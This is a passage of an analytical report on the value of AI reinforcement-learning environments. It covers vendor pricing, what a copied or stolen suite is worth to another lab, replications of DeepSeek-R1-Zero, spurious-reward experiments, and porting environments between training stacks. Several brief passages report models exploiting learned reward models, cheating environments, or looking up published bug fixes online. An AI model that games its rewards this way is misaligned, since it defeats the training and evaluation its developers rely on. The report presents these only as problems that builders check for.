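The second lab uses the same base model and amount of compute in both cases, so an artifact that only duplicates something the lab already has scores zero, however much it cost to make.

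The value also depends on the second lab's base model. Foody's rule of thumb is that a model learns best from tasks it passes only once or twice in 16 attempts. If a model passes a task with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one pass in 16 is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶. For a model that passes 10% of the time, this is about 81%. For one that passes 0.1% of the time, it is about 1.6%, so GRPO would almost never have a passing attempt to learn from. The same legal tasks could therefore be very valuable to one lab and nearly useless to another. Better open models therefore make existing environments more valuable to outsiders. Foody similarly says that recent open models give companies a foundation for specialist training.

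### The comparison with pretraining code

Pretraining code and an environment suite differ in what another lab would need to add, how easily it could understand them, and how much of each it could already get for free.

| | Pretraining code | Environment suite |
|---|---|---|
| Needed before it is useful | A filtered corpus, a large computing cluster, a full pretraining run, and then post-training | A capable base model, RL software, computing for rollouts, and sometimes a judge model |
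| Legibility | Engineers can read the code, but the reasons for many settings lie in earlier experiments | Prompts and rubrics are in ordinary language, and tests show what counts as success |
| First sign of its value | After training runs | When a model first attempts the tasks |
| Already public | Software capable of training large models, though not the leading labs' own versions | Many mathematics and coding tasks, but few expert-graded office tasks |

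On this comparison, the suite looks more useful to copy than pretraining code. A lab with a strong open model could start using it at once and run it as a benchmark before paying for any training. Stolen pretraining code would mainly help a lab train more efficiently than it could with public software. Kourabi and Patel add that every lab had access to the same data for pretraining, but not for RL.

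But the definition favours environments, because it takes the second lab's base model as given, and pretraining code is useful only for making a new one. A fair test would let the lab spend some of its compute on a new pretraining run and count any improvement in the final model. The comparison is also uneven because an environment suite is largely data, so its closest equivalent in pretraining is the filtered corpus, along with the lab's methods for selecting and mixing the text. A suite could easily be worth more than the pretraining code alone but less than the code and corpus together.

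### What should follow if the view is right

Two teams that train the same base model on the same suite of environments should get similar results even if they use different published algorithms. Teams that use the same algorithm but different suites should produce models that improve at different things. Open projects should come closest to the leading labs in mathematics and coding, where good tasks are public, and lag further behind in office work.

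An environment suite built for one lab should also improve another lab's model with little adaptation. Mercor's business partly depends on this. Foody says Mercor has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on ready-made datasets that it sells to several customers, mostly newer labs. Kourabi and Patel believe that Surge sells to the Chinese labs Moonshot and Z.ai, and that access to such environments played a huge part in the improvement of Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. They give no measurements, but if they are right, capability is already moving between countries through ordinary sales.

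Prices should rise as labs spend more on RL. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) argue that a lab that spends about $2,400 of computing on a task over its lifetime would be foolish to skimp on the task itself. In August 2025 they predicted that labs would pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly reported $200 to $2,000 in early 2026. Foody later gave $2,000 as an example for legal tasks, within a range of $50 to $10,000. So the forecast was about right for expensive tasks, but cheap ones are still sold. Foody also says that some labs might buy 50,000 tasks a month. At $2,000 each, those would cost $100 million, more than half of Mercor's revenue from all customers in June, so tasks bought in bulk are probably much cheaper.

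The premium for exclusive rights is better evidence than a high price, which may only show that a task took many hours to write. Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that an exclusive deal costs four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one. A lab that buys exclusive rights is therefore paying mostly to keep the files from its competitors. It would be unlikely to do this if it thought the files were useless to them.

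A stolen suite of environments and graders should be most valuable to a lab that has a strong base model and plenty of computing but cannot easily hire experts to write the tasks. Such a lab could gain nearly as much by copying a vendor's files as by breaking into the customer's systems, if the vendor kept copies of the final graders. But it would not get the new tasks that the experts write once models have learned to pass the stolen ones.

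## The case that the know-how lies elsewhere

Two rival explanations account for the same spending without placing a lab's know-how in its environments. The first is that environments are cheap inputs. On this view, pretraining gives a model its ability, computing power and a stable training stack (the software and hardware for running rollouts, grading them and updating the model) bring that ability out, and models increasingly write the environments. The second is that the know-how belongs to the people who choose tasks, manage experts and repair graders, and that a suite of environments is only what they had finished by a certain date. The two explanations also conflict with each other, because work that a model can do cheaply doesn't need a skilled organisation.

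### Environments as cheap inputs

A model learns nothing from a task it never passes. Several people told Barber and Denain that they want a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. The model must therefore already have most of the skill. The method of solving the task comes from the model, and RL uses the environment's score to make a rare success common.

But training on a well-chosen series of tasks could lead a model to skills that its base model never showed. One interviewee suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, because after some training on the easier tasks, the model can learn the ones it always failed.

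Lab budgets seem to support the cheap-input argument. Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026, compared with the $1 billion that Anthropic reportedly discussed spending on environments in a year. They expect computing spending to far exceed environment spending, even allowing for Anthropic's smaller size. Will Brown of Prime Intellect says in Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments* that RL uses a lot of computing to get a small signal. He thinks the trade is useful because expert data is hard to scale and RL gets more out of a limited amount. On his account, expert data is still the bottleneck, so its small share of the budget may partly reflect its scarcity.

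The training stack is a stronger candidate for where the know-how lies. *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, points out that companies get only one or a few attempts at their largest runs, often on new computing clusters, and frequently make mistakes. No environment contains the skill of keeping such a run working. Small runs can be much simpler. *JustRL*, for example, trains a 1.5-billion-parameter model with standard GRPO and a lightweight rule-based checker. Even at large scale, Redwood doubts that avoiding these mistakes would help more than a fourfold increase in computing, or about half a year of progress.

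Redwood argued against expecting AI progress to jump once labs obtained good environments, because labs had already been acquiring better ones and any extra effort on environments would come out of other work that was nearly as productive. It expects environment quality to matter a great deal but probably not to be the main driver of progress. If labs can substitute one kind of improvement for another so easily, a lab that lost access to a particular suite of environments would lose less than the suite had contributed, because it could spend the money elsewhere.

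### Models that write environments

DeepSeek generated more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts to train its V3.2 model, according to its paper, as quoted in *Post training with RL*. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, describes how pipelines that generate environments divide the work. In Scale-SWE, one agent builds the coding environment, another writes the unit tests and a third writes the problem statement. In CLI-Gym, agents break a working system to produce errors for command-line tasks.

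A pipeline can also adjust difficulty to the model being trained. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) starts with verified tasks and makes each one harder, easier or more varied. It and the three methods it was compared with each used fewer than three million tokens to produce 100 verified environments.

In robotics, coding agents at Einsia AI (2026) turned videos of real robots into 10,807 simulated tasks with reference solutions and graders. A separate agent rejected simulations in which objects passed through each other or the grader reported a false success. The company says fine-tuning a model on about 17,000 rollouts raised its success rate on held-out tasks from 0.8% to 21.2%. These claims come from a press release, but they suggest that models can do some of the quality control as well as build the environments.

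These pipelines work best where something outside the model, such as a test suite or a physics simulator, can check whether an attempt succeeded. Office work often has no such check, so Mercor's Brendan Foody wants people to write the rubrics. He makes an exception for weaker models, which can learn from tasks written by a stronger one. A lab behind the frontier may have access to a stronger model, but the leading lab does not. The labs with the most to gain from stealing a suite of environments could therefore most easily generate a substitute.

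The gains can be small when a model builds its own environments. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) report that their method improved results from 72.4 to 74.8. They suggest that stable self-improvement depends on constructing problems that stay beyond the model's reach, rather than on producing more data.

Redwood expected models to take over this work gradually. In 2025 it guessed that engineers need a few days to make a high-quality new class of environments. To do this mostly alone, a model might have to complete 24-hour tasks at least 80% of the time, which Redwood expected in perhaps three years. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cited a finding by METR, an organisation that measures how long a task models can complete, that Claude Mythos Preview handled tasks of at least 16 hours. METR's main measure requires success only half the time, so Redwood's threshold is stricter,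 but models may reach it sooner than Redwood expected.

Vendors still pay for human expertise. Companies are hiring former lawyers, investment bankers and management consultants to recreate professional work, according to WOWO's *AI Companies Are Creating Fictional Workplaces*, which relays a December 2026 report in The Atlantic. One simulated lawsuit has more than 100 fictional documents, including Medicaid records and a death certificate.

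### What the prices show

Labs sign environment contracts worth six or seven figures a quarter and pay several times more for exclusive rights, which they would have little reason to do if environments were cheap everywhere. Foody told Sequoia Capital's audience that Mercor's experts worked 2.5 million hours in the second quarter, equivalent to about 4,800 people working full time. At his example price of $2,000 for a legal task, the 1,800 tasks in Mercor's GLM 4.7 training run would cost a customer $3.6 million, about seven times the cost of the run's computing.

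Perhaps only part of the product is cheap. *RL environments are worthless*, by the vendor Chakra Labs, argues that labs are buying tasks and that simulated applications are only a way to deliver them. Chakra sells task design, so this is also a sales pitch. The application can matter too, since training on shallow simulations in Microsoft's *Echoverse* experiments made a model worse at using a real website. Still, the distinction between tasks and applications explains why a lab might have a model write a simple web application and then pay a lawyer to write the tasks.

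High prices don't refute the whole cheap-input argument. Redwood thinks a lab could reasonably spend about as much on an environment as on the computing to train with it, give or take a factor of ten. A lab that believed its gains came mainly from computing would still pay well to avoid wasting it on bad tasks.

The claim about base models faces a different problem, because models improve between releases without a new base. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* attributes the entire difference between Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 to post-training. If this is right, the base model alone cannot explain the improvement, but more RL compute might explain it as well as better environments. Kourabi and Patel make a similar claim about OpenAI's models. They add that OpenAI has since fixed its pretraining problems and can again make progress from larger pretraining runs. An ageing base model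 had presumably been holding it back.

### How far simulated practice reaches

Other critics doubt that simulations can teach much of the work that people do. Understanding AI's *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* compares office work with robotics. A robot can learn to walk in simulation because the floor stays still. Hammering a nail is harder to learn this way, because small errors in the simulated forces can lead the robot to learn a technique that fails with a real hammer. The article argues that white-collar work has the same problem, even though it mostly happens on computers.

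Foody concedes part of this. When he asks people how much of their work involves others, most say 60–70%, but he estimates that only about 1% of evaluations measure how well models interact with people. A model trained in an environment without colleagues and clients may learn to handle the documents but not the rest of the job. This weakens the case that existing suites hold a lab's know-how, but if realistic colleagues are hard to simulate, a suite that simulated them well would be unusually valuable.

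The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that either models will soon learn on the job by themselves, which makes teaching them skills in advance pointless, or they won't, in which case he sees little reason to expect human-like AI soon. Environments would become worthless only in the first case, and only once such learning works. A lab that needs a model to use spreadsheets this year would still benefit from a spreadsheet environment.

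### Know-how in people and process

Good environments might be scarce because few organisations can make them reliably. One founder told Barber and Denain that experts are fairly easy to find, but "managing them and doing quality control is hard". Another said the only thing keeping the company from earning more was the difficulty of producing more tasks at the required quality. One founder said of the large data companies that "they have the guys". A copy of last year's tasks would not give a rival the same ability to staff new projects.

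A lab researcher complained that there are many useless environments because everyone has a model write "a buggy website which isn't useful". If almost anyone can produce a website clone, the valuable skill is making it realistic and recognising when it would teach a model the wrong thing.

Much of this skill goes into checking. When no model can pass a task, a second annotator can try it without seeing the solution, to find out whether it is possible. Brown told Sequoia Capital that builders also do small or medium-sized training runs on an environment to see whether the model finds a way to cheat. Foody says an AI assistant helps experts examine a model's rollout and understand where it went wrong.

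Choosing tasks for a suite requires a different kind of judgement. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a gradual range of difficulty and tasks that build on common skills. One suggested discarding a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. Under that rule, a stolen suite would shrink as the thief's model improved, and the thief would have no way to renew it. Anthropic divides the work of building a model into engineering and research, where research includes deciding what to run and interpreting the results. A suite records some of these decisions, but whoever holds it must still make the later ones.

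However, a lab can use a finished environment without help from the people who built it. Prime Intellect designed its public environments to install easily in several different training systems. One of the most widely adapted, WikiSearch, trains a model to search Wikipedia pages, and users can substitute their own documents and keep the rest. Finished environments are also sold commercially. ChinaTalk found at least nine American companies that sell training data to Chinese labs, some of it as environments, with total sales of roughly half a billion dollars. ChinaTalk attributes much of an environment's quality to the vendor's network of experts, but a lab can train on the environment without having such a network.

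The skill of making environments may also lose value. Redwood Research expects better methods of creating training data to transfer less well than other algorithmic advances to models several years later. An experienced team would then have to keep relearning parts of the skill, though presumably faster than a new team would learn them. Some of the skill is recorded in files. Brown says Prime Intellect puts its researchers' knowledge into software libraries, documentation and instructions for coding agents. A thief who copied those along with the environments would also get part of the process for making them.

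The people-and-process argument is therefore stronger for a lab's long-term advantage than for a single training run. A rival with its own researchers could use a stolen suite immediately and hire a vendor to write new tasks later.

### The questions in dispute

The answers may differ by field. Models can already generate many mathematics and coding tasks, while a legal task may still need a lawyer to write it and another to check it. The table lists which answers would favour each explanation.

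| Question | Environments hold the know-how | Environments are cheap inputs | People and process hold the know-how |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the same computing, does a better suite or a better base model add more? | The suite | The base model | The suite, if its builders keep adjusting it |
| Can a model write reliable graders for work at the limit of its ability? | Rarely, outside mathematics and code | Increasingly, in most fields | Only under expert supervision |
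| How much does a copied suite help another lab? | A great deal, with little adaptation | Little more than tasks the lab could generate | A great deal at first, then less without its builders |
| How soon do models outgrow the tasks? | Slowly enough to train several models | It hardly matters, because replacements are cheap | Quickly, so the ability to make new tasks matters most |
| What limits the supply of good environments? | Expert judgement, which graders can capture | Mainly computing and the quality of the models that write them | Management and quality control |

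## What open replications show about where reasoning ability comes from

Leading labs rarely publish their training tasks, so outsiders who want to match a result have to find or write their own. If they succeed from the same base model, the lab's particular tasks were not essential. The best-known attempts followed DeepSeek's release of its R1 models in January 2025. Nearly all concern mathematics, where an environment is little more than a question with a known answer. There is much less evidence about agents that work in software.

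### What DeepSeek published

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two reasoning models. DeepSeek trained the simpler one, R1-Zero, from the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base using RL with GRPO and no supervised fine-tuning. A rule-based grader gave equally weighted rewards for a correct answer and for putting the reasoning and the answer inside the required markers. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for these tasks because it had found that models exploit them during long runs.

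The main test was AIME 2024, the American exam that OpenAI had also used to present o1. RL raised R1-Zero's score on a single attempt from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised it further, to 86.7%. The 77.9% comes from the revised paper; *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), written soon after the release, gives 71.0%. R1 itself, which DeepSeek also trained for readability and general usefulness, reached 79.8%.

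DeepSeek ran 10,400 updates, each using 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. The score jumped around update 8,200, when DeepSeek raised the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. Part of the gain therefore came from allowing longer answers, apparently to the same questions.

DeepSeek released the models' weights, the prompt template and the main settings, but not the questions. The revised paper lists 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 from programming contests, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, 15,000 logic problems and 8,000 bugs to fix. These counts are hard to reconcile with R1-Zero's training run, which drew 32 questions 10,400 times. That makes 332,800 draws, which the paper describes as 1.6 passes through the data, implying about 208,000 questions, more than twice the number listed. The list may describe only the later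 R1, but either way an outsider cannot tell exactly which questions R1-Zero was trained on.

The counts also affect Mechanize's estimate of how many tasks labs will need, which assumed that R1 trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems. That figure may come from the worked reasoning examples for supervised fine-tuning, which number roughly 600,000 in the revised paper. At five minutes each, 600,000 problems would take a person about six years of continuous work, while 26,000 would take about three months and 208,000 about two years. With the lower counts and Mechanize's other assumptions, a run a thousand times larger would need between 250 and 2,000 years of human work instead of 6,000.

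The paper gives more detail on how DeepSeek built graders for some programming problems. Contest sites keep their test cases private, so for 7,655 problems DeepSeek had an earlier model write programs that generate test inputs. DeepSeek removed tests that rejected solutions known to be correct. From the rest, it kept those that caught solutions known to be wrong, and anyone with an archive of past submissions could do the same.

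### Matching the score from the same base model

DeepSeek also tried RL on Qwen2.5-32B, an open base model from Alibaba, and reached 47% on AIME 2024. Outsiders could download the same base model, train it with their own problems and software, and compare their results with DeepSeek's.

In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected about 129,000 problems, mostly from public sources. Their grader only compares the final answer with the reference answer, which takes two lines of code with a public library. They trained with PPO instead of GRPO and reached 48.1%. For the last 100 of their 1,200 steps, they used only the roughly 13,000 problems the model had solved fewer than four times in 64 attempts. They released their code, settings, training data and weights.

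*DAPO* (2025), from a team at ByteDance and two universities, reports 50% with only 17,000 problems, which the team released. To make answers easy to check, the team had a model rewrite questions so that every answer is a whole number. For example, if the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, the new question asks for a + b + c.

The team's first run, with plain GRPO, reached only 30%. The researchers then changed the training method in five steps:

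- They ignored answers that ran into the length limit, instead of penalising them (36%).
- They let the probability of rare tokens rise faster (38%).
- They added a graduated penalty for very long answers (41%).
- They gave every token equal weight, so that long answers counted for more (42%).
- They discarded questions on which all attempts passed or all failed (50%).

The order of the changes affects how much each one seems to contribute. But the team started from the same base model each time, so the total gain of 20 points is good evidence that the training stack contains valuable know-how. The team suspected that DeepSeek had left important details out of its paper, because other groups had also struggled to reproduce the result. Any advantage this gave DeepSeek was brief, since the team published its solution in March 2025, two months after R1.

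| Training run | Base model | Problems | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, R1-Zero | DeepSeek-V3-Base (671 billion parameters) | Private | 77.9% |
| DeepSeek, run on Qwen | Qwen2.5-32B | Private | 47% |
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B | 129,000 | 48.1% |
| *DAPO*, plain GRPO | Qwen2.5-32B | 17,000 | 30% |
| *DAPO*, all changes | Qwen2.5-32B | 17,000 | 50% |

Two collections of very different sizes thus worked as well as DeepSeek's private one. They probably overlap with it, since all three draw on competition problems, but the replications did not require access to DeepSeek's files.

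The base model made a larger difference. DeepSeek scored about 30 points higher with its own base model than with Qwen2.5-32B, although the two runs may have differed in other ways. Hu and colleagues applied nearly the same procedure to four sizes of Qwen2.5. On AIME 2024, the model with 0.5 billion parameters scored 1.0%, the 1.5-billion model 3.5%, the 7-billion model 17.9% and the 32-billion model 48.1%.

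More problems also helped, at least up to a point. Hu and colleagues enlarged the training set from the 7,500 problems of MATH, a standard academic collection, to 57,000. Results kept improving with the larger set, while training on MATH alone soon stopped producing gains. The experiment changed both the number and the variety of problems. DAPO's good result with 17,000 problems suggests that careful selection and a better training method can make up for a smaller collection.

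Hu and colleagues' training run used about 9.8 million attempts, nearly twice as many as DeepSeek's R1-Zero, though they say they needed only a tenth as many training steps. Each of their steps used 8,192 attempts, compared with 512 for R1-Zero, so the lower step count does not show that they used less computing.

### Training with the wrong rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested how much the grader matters by replacing it with worse ones. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, on problems from the open DeepScaleR project and changed only the reward. One version gave a reward of 1 or 0 at random. Another rewarded only answers that matched a particular wrong answer, and a third rewarded any answer that the model put in a box, right or wrong. The table shows the gains in percentage points on AIME 2024 and on MATH-500, a 500-problem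 test on which the model initially scored 49.4%.

| Reward for | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | +29.1 | +15.3 |
| Particular wrong answers | +24.1 | +10.2 |
| Random attempts | +21.4 | +10.2 |
| Boxed answers | +13.8 | +10.3 |

Accurate graders still have value because Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with random or wrong rewards. OLMo2-7B gained 15.5 points on MATH-500 from correct rewards and nothing substantial from the others. Even for Qwen, correct rewards were clearly better on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models' training data. The other rewards changed Qwen's score on that test by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

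Part of the explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math learned in pretraining to often write Python code while working through a problem, even though it cannot run the code. Before RL, 65% of its answers included code, and 60.9% of those were correct, compared with 28.0% of the rest. After RL, even with random rewards, around 90% of its answers included code. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this change would have raised the overall score from about 49% to 58%. That increase is less than half of the gain from random rewards, so something else must have improved as well.

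Random rewards can push a model in a particular direction even though they contain no information about which answers are right. The revised version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes this to clipping, GRPO's limit on how far a token's probability can move in one update. In an example from the *DAPO* paper, a limit of 20% lets a token with a probability of 1% rise only to 1.2%, while a token at 90% has a ceiling of 108%, so the limit doesn't restrict its rise. On this account, random rewards push tokens up and down equally often, but common tokens have more room to rise, so the model drifts towards what it already did most.

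Other researchers suspect that Qwen had seen the test. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the gains from random rewards on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but not for Llama. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable graders, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of the text, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards produced stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that spurious rewards lead Qwen to retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

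The starting scores may also have been too low. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that Qwen's base models do much worse with the official chat format, so some of the apparent gain may come from adapting to the format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found discrepancies between the starting scores in several RL papers, including this one, and official or standardised results.

The cause is still in dispute. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's choices are. *Checking the Checkers* also describes evidence that the bias from clipping is too small to explain the gains, and that some models outside the Qwen family improve too. It considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping rules and models. Even so, an environment vendor that advertises gains from training a Qwen model should also give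 buyers the results of training with random rewards on the same tasks.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) varied the base model instead, running RL on versions of OLMo-2 saved at different points in its pretraining, using synthetic school-mathematics problems. Correct rewards barely improved the earliest versions but did improve later ones. Some runs on versions saved during mid-training, a late stage before post-training, reached high accuracy even with random rewards. Memorised answers are a less likely explanation here because the problems were synthetic. The same questions and grader therefore went from nearly useless to very useful as the base model's training progressed.

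### Does RL teach anything new?

These results suggest that RL often brings out abilities a model already has. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

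Suppose a base model solves one problem on 20% of its attempts and another on 2%. After RL, it solves the first on 90% of its attempts but never solves the second. The average results would be:

| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 45% |
| 8 | 49% | 50% |
| 128 | 96% | 50% |

The trained model is much better for someone who asks only once. But it can solve only one of the two problems, while the base model, given 128 attempts, will almost certainly solve the first and probably the second.

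Yue and colleagues found that models trained with RL did better than their base models on a single attempt at problems in mathematics, coding and questions about images, but the base models overtook them when each was allowed tens or hundreds of attempts per problem. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that current RL makes a model more likely to use reasoning it could already produce, and sometimes narrows the range of problems it can solve. Training on a stronger model's outputs did widen that range.

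With so many attempts, a model might reach the right number by luck. To check this, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The base model had answered 25 of these, and for 24 of them at least one correct answer had valid reasoning. The trained model had at least one such answer for 23 out of 25. Luck is unlikely to explain success in coding, because a program has to pass every test.

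Yue and colleagues also compared six RL algorithms and found only small differences. This seems to conflict with *DAPO*, in which changes to the training method added 20 points. However, Yue and colleagues tested 7-billion-parameter models on different benchmarks, so they may have missed problems that appear only in larger runs.

The study's main weakness is that its models had limited training. Many of the mathematics models had trained only on GSM8K and MATH, and Hu and colleagues found that training on MATH alone leads to an early plateau. Results from a model that has stopped improving on a small set of familiar problems cannot show what training on a large and varied suite would do.

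Longer training may change the result. NVIDIA disagrees with Yue and colleagues about whether RL can extend a model's abilities. Its paper *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that an earlier NVIDIA method, ProRL, expanded the range of problems that models could solve by training for many more steps. After thousands of steps, however, the gains shrank, and performance levelled off or began to fall. NVIDIA's next method, BroRL, increased the number of rollouts instead.

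Better-chosen tasks may help too. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) tests a method that finds problems a model fails even after many attempts, then gives the model some help from a teacher on a few of them. Once the model sometimes succeeds, ordinary RL can reinforce the new approach. This improved pass@256 more consistently than plain RL. RL alone did not produce the gain, since the teacher supplied something the model lacked, but the result suggests that a lab can extend the range of problems a model can solve by controlling which ones it practises and when.

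Even if Yue and colleagues are right, environments would still have value. A base model that solves a problem once in 128 attempts is useful only to someone who can find the correct attempt. In mathematics, that requires a known answer, and for a legal document, a lawyer might have to read all 128 versions. A good grader identifies correct attempts during training, so that afterwards the user needs only one attempt. Ability could therefore come from the base model while valuable know-how lies in the grader.

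### Varying the number and kind of environments

To measure the value of environments directly, a researcher would change only the environments and keep the base model, compute and number of tasks the same. Public experiments come close to this but usually change something else too.

*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) trained one copy of Llama3.1-8B Instruct on 25,000 real programming-contest problems and another on 20,000 synthetic problems from four environments (induction, abduction, deduction and fuzzing). In such environments, the model typically has to write a program from examples, work out a program's input or output, or find inputs that make a program fail. The second model did better on mathematics, which was in neither training set, and solved more coding problems within ten attempts. The paper concludes that adding environments is a separate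 way to scale training. But the two training sets also differed in whether their problems were real or synthetic, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from having four environments.

*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) compared how well different training environments preserve a model's performance in areas it did not train on. The best ones gave the model a lot of information to process and required more complex planning. Realism mattered less than one might expect. Training on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, carried over well even to SciWorld, a more realistic environment. This weakens the case for paying vendors for faithful copies of office software, although the study measured performance outside the training area, and customers may mostly care about performance inside it. The paper calls its evidence indicative because it compared only a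 few environments.

The harness can also vary, which adds another difficulty. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that studies which add tasks or environments often use the same harness throughout. A model trained this way might learn habits that suit one set of tools, and adding environments would not necessarily correct them.

The environments in academic studies are also simpler than the ones labs buy. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) uses five: an online shop, question answering with search results, household tasks described in text, a grid world, and Minecraft-style crafting. The models have three and seven billion parameters and can take at most 20 turns in testing. Experiments with four or five environments cannot show whether a lab would benefit from going from 100 environments to the 1,800 or more that DeepSeek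 generated for V3.2.

The quality of environments is easier to test than their quantity, because a researcher can repair one environment and train the model again. The *Echoverse* repair that more than doubled a model's score is probably the best public evidence that the environment matters. The closest evidence on the effect of using many environments is the Qwen team's account of Qwen3.5, which does not isolate that effect.

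### What a successful replication leaves unexplained

Outsiders matched DeepSeek's score on Qwen2.5-32B without DeepSeek's training problems, but they did not create the base model's abilities. R1-Zero also started from a model familiar with reasoning. DeepSeek says V3-Base trained only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. It also says the base model had seen a large amount of step-by-step reasoning about mathematics and code. RL could then select the best of the solutions the model could already produce.

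Some later projects started from models that had already been trained to reason. DeepCoder-14B, which Yue and colleagues call the strongest open coding model trained with RL at the time, began as a model distilled from R1. So did DeepScaleR's 1.5-billion-parameter model, which is described in the paper's title as surpassing OpenAI's o1-preview. Hu and colleagues started from an ordinary Qwen base model of the same size and reached only 3.5% on AIME 2024, so most of DeepScaleR's success probably came from its starting model. These projects show that outsiders can improve a reasoning model with public problems, but they don't show that outsiders could have built one without help from a leading lab.

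Mathematics is also unusually well suited to replication. The graders are simple because the builders leave out whatever they cannot easily grade. DeepSeek excluded proofs, Hu and colleagues excluded proofs and multiple-choice questions, and the DAPO team rewrote its questions to have whole-number answers. Leaving out whatever is hard to grade would remove much of office work, such as deciding whether a contract protects the client or a report answers the manager's question.

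R1 shows how much harder longer tasks were. DeepSeek had 8,000 bug-fixing problems with tests, but it did not apply large-scale RL to software engineering because the tests took too long to run. R1-Zero solved 43.2% of tasks on SWE-bench Verified and R1 solved 49.2%, and DeepSeek says R1 was not a huge improvement over V3 in software engineering. DeepSeek lacked the infrastructure to run environments quickly, and a copy of the tasks would not have solved that problem.

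*SWE-rebench V2* has since made coding easier for outsiders to study. They can check whether training on its public tasks produces gains similar to those from a lab's private collection, although they would still need enough computing power for long rollouts.

Skill at office work probably depends more on training environments than skill at mathematics does. The web contains many worked solutions to mathematics problems but few complete records of how someone prepared a tax return or negotiated a contract, so a base model is less likely to know the method already. This shortage is partly why data companies now buy other companies' internal files. The large gain that Mercor reported from its legal tasks fits this explanation, but Mercor did not say how the model performed with many attempts or with random rewards. A much clearer test would be to train one copy of the same model on Mercor's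 tasks and another on an equal number of generated tasks, then test both on work that neither supplier designed.

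## Whether a copied environment works in another lab's training system

Developers build an environment for a particular training stack, so another lab that copies the files has to make them work with its own model, tools and machines. Large labs already do this with open collections. According to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team took code repositories, tests and evaluation scripts from public projects, including the predecessor of *SWE-rebench V2*, and inserted new bugs into the code to produce about 800,000 coding tasks. But the developers of those projects intended other people to use them, whereas a lab's private suite may depend on internal services and undocumented settings.

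### What the second lab has to match

The table lists these dependencies layer by layer. The estimates of effort are judgements, not measurements, and assume an experienced engineering team.

| Layer | What the second lab has to do | Likely effort |
|---|---|---|
| Container images and licences | Load the images and supply any missing licence keys | Hours, or weeks if it must replace a commercial program |
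| External services and credentials | Open its own accounts or build local substitutes | Hours for an account, weeks for a substitute |
| Tool definitions | Translate tool names and arguments into the form its model expects | Hours |
| Harness and context management | Connect the tasks to its own harness or adopt the copied one | Weeks |
| Prompt format | Change the system prompt and the markers around messages | Hours, plus a check that scores have not fallen |
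| Judge model | Obtain the same judge or test a replacement | Hours for the same judge, a new measurement campaign for another |
| Sandbox capacity | Run thousands of containers at once | Hours if it already trains agents, otherwise weeks or more |
| Difficulty record | Measure pass rates again with its own model | A new measurement campaign |

Images are easy to move. Even the 26 tebibytes of images from *SWE-rebench V2* would take only about six and a half hours to copy over a ten-gigabit connection. Many tasks come with a way to check that they still work. *SKT* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that generates tasks for agents that follow written instruction packages called skills. Like *FACET*, the pipeline requires the grader to give each task's reference solution full marks. A second lab that had copied the solutions could run the same check and find most of the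 broken tasks within hours.

Commercial software and online services can cause more trouble. Even if a thief ignores the licence terms, some programs won't start without contacting their maker's licence server. The first lab's passwords for outside services would probably stop working, and using them could reveal the theft. Tan and colleagues avoid outside services by accepting a task only if all the information it needs is available locally. This makes the task more reliable, but also easier to copy.

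Some important settings are not in the container image. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes restricting the containers' network access so that the model cannot download the published fix for a bug. If a second lab ran the same image with an open connection, its model might learn to look up answers instead of repairing code.

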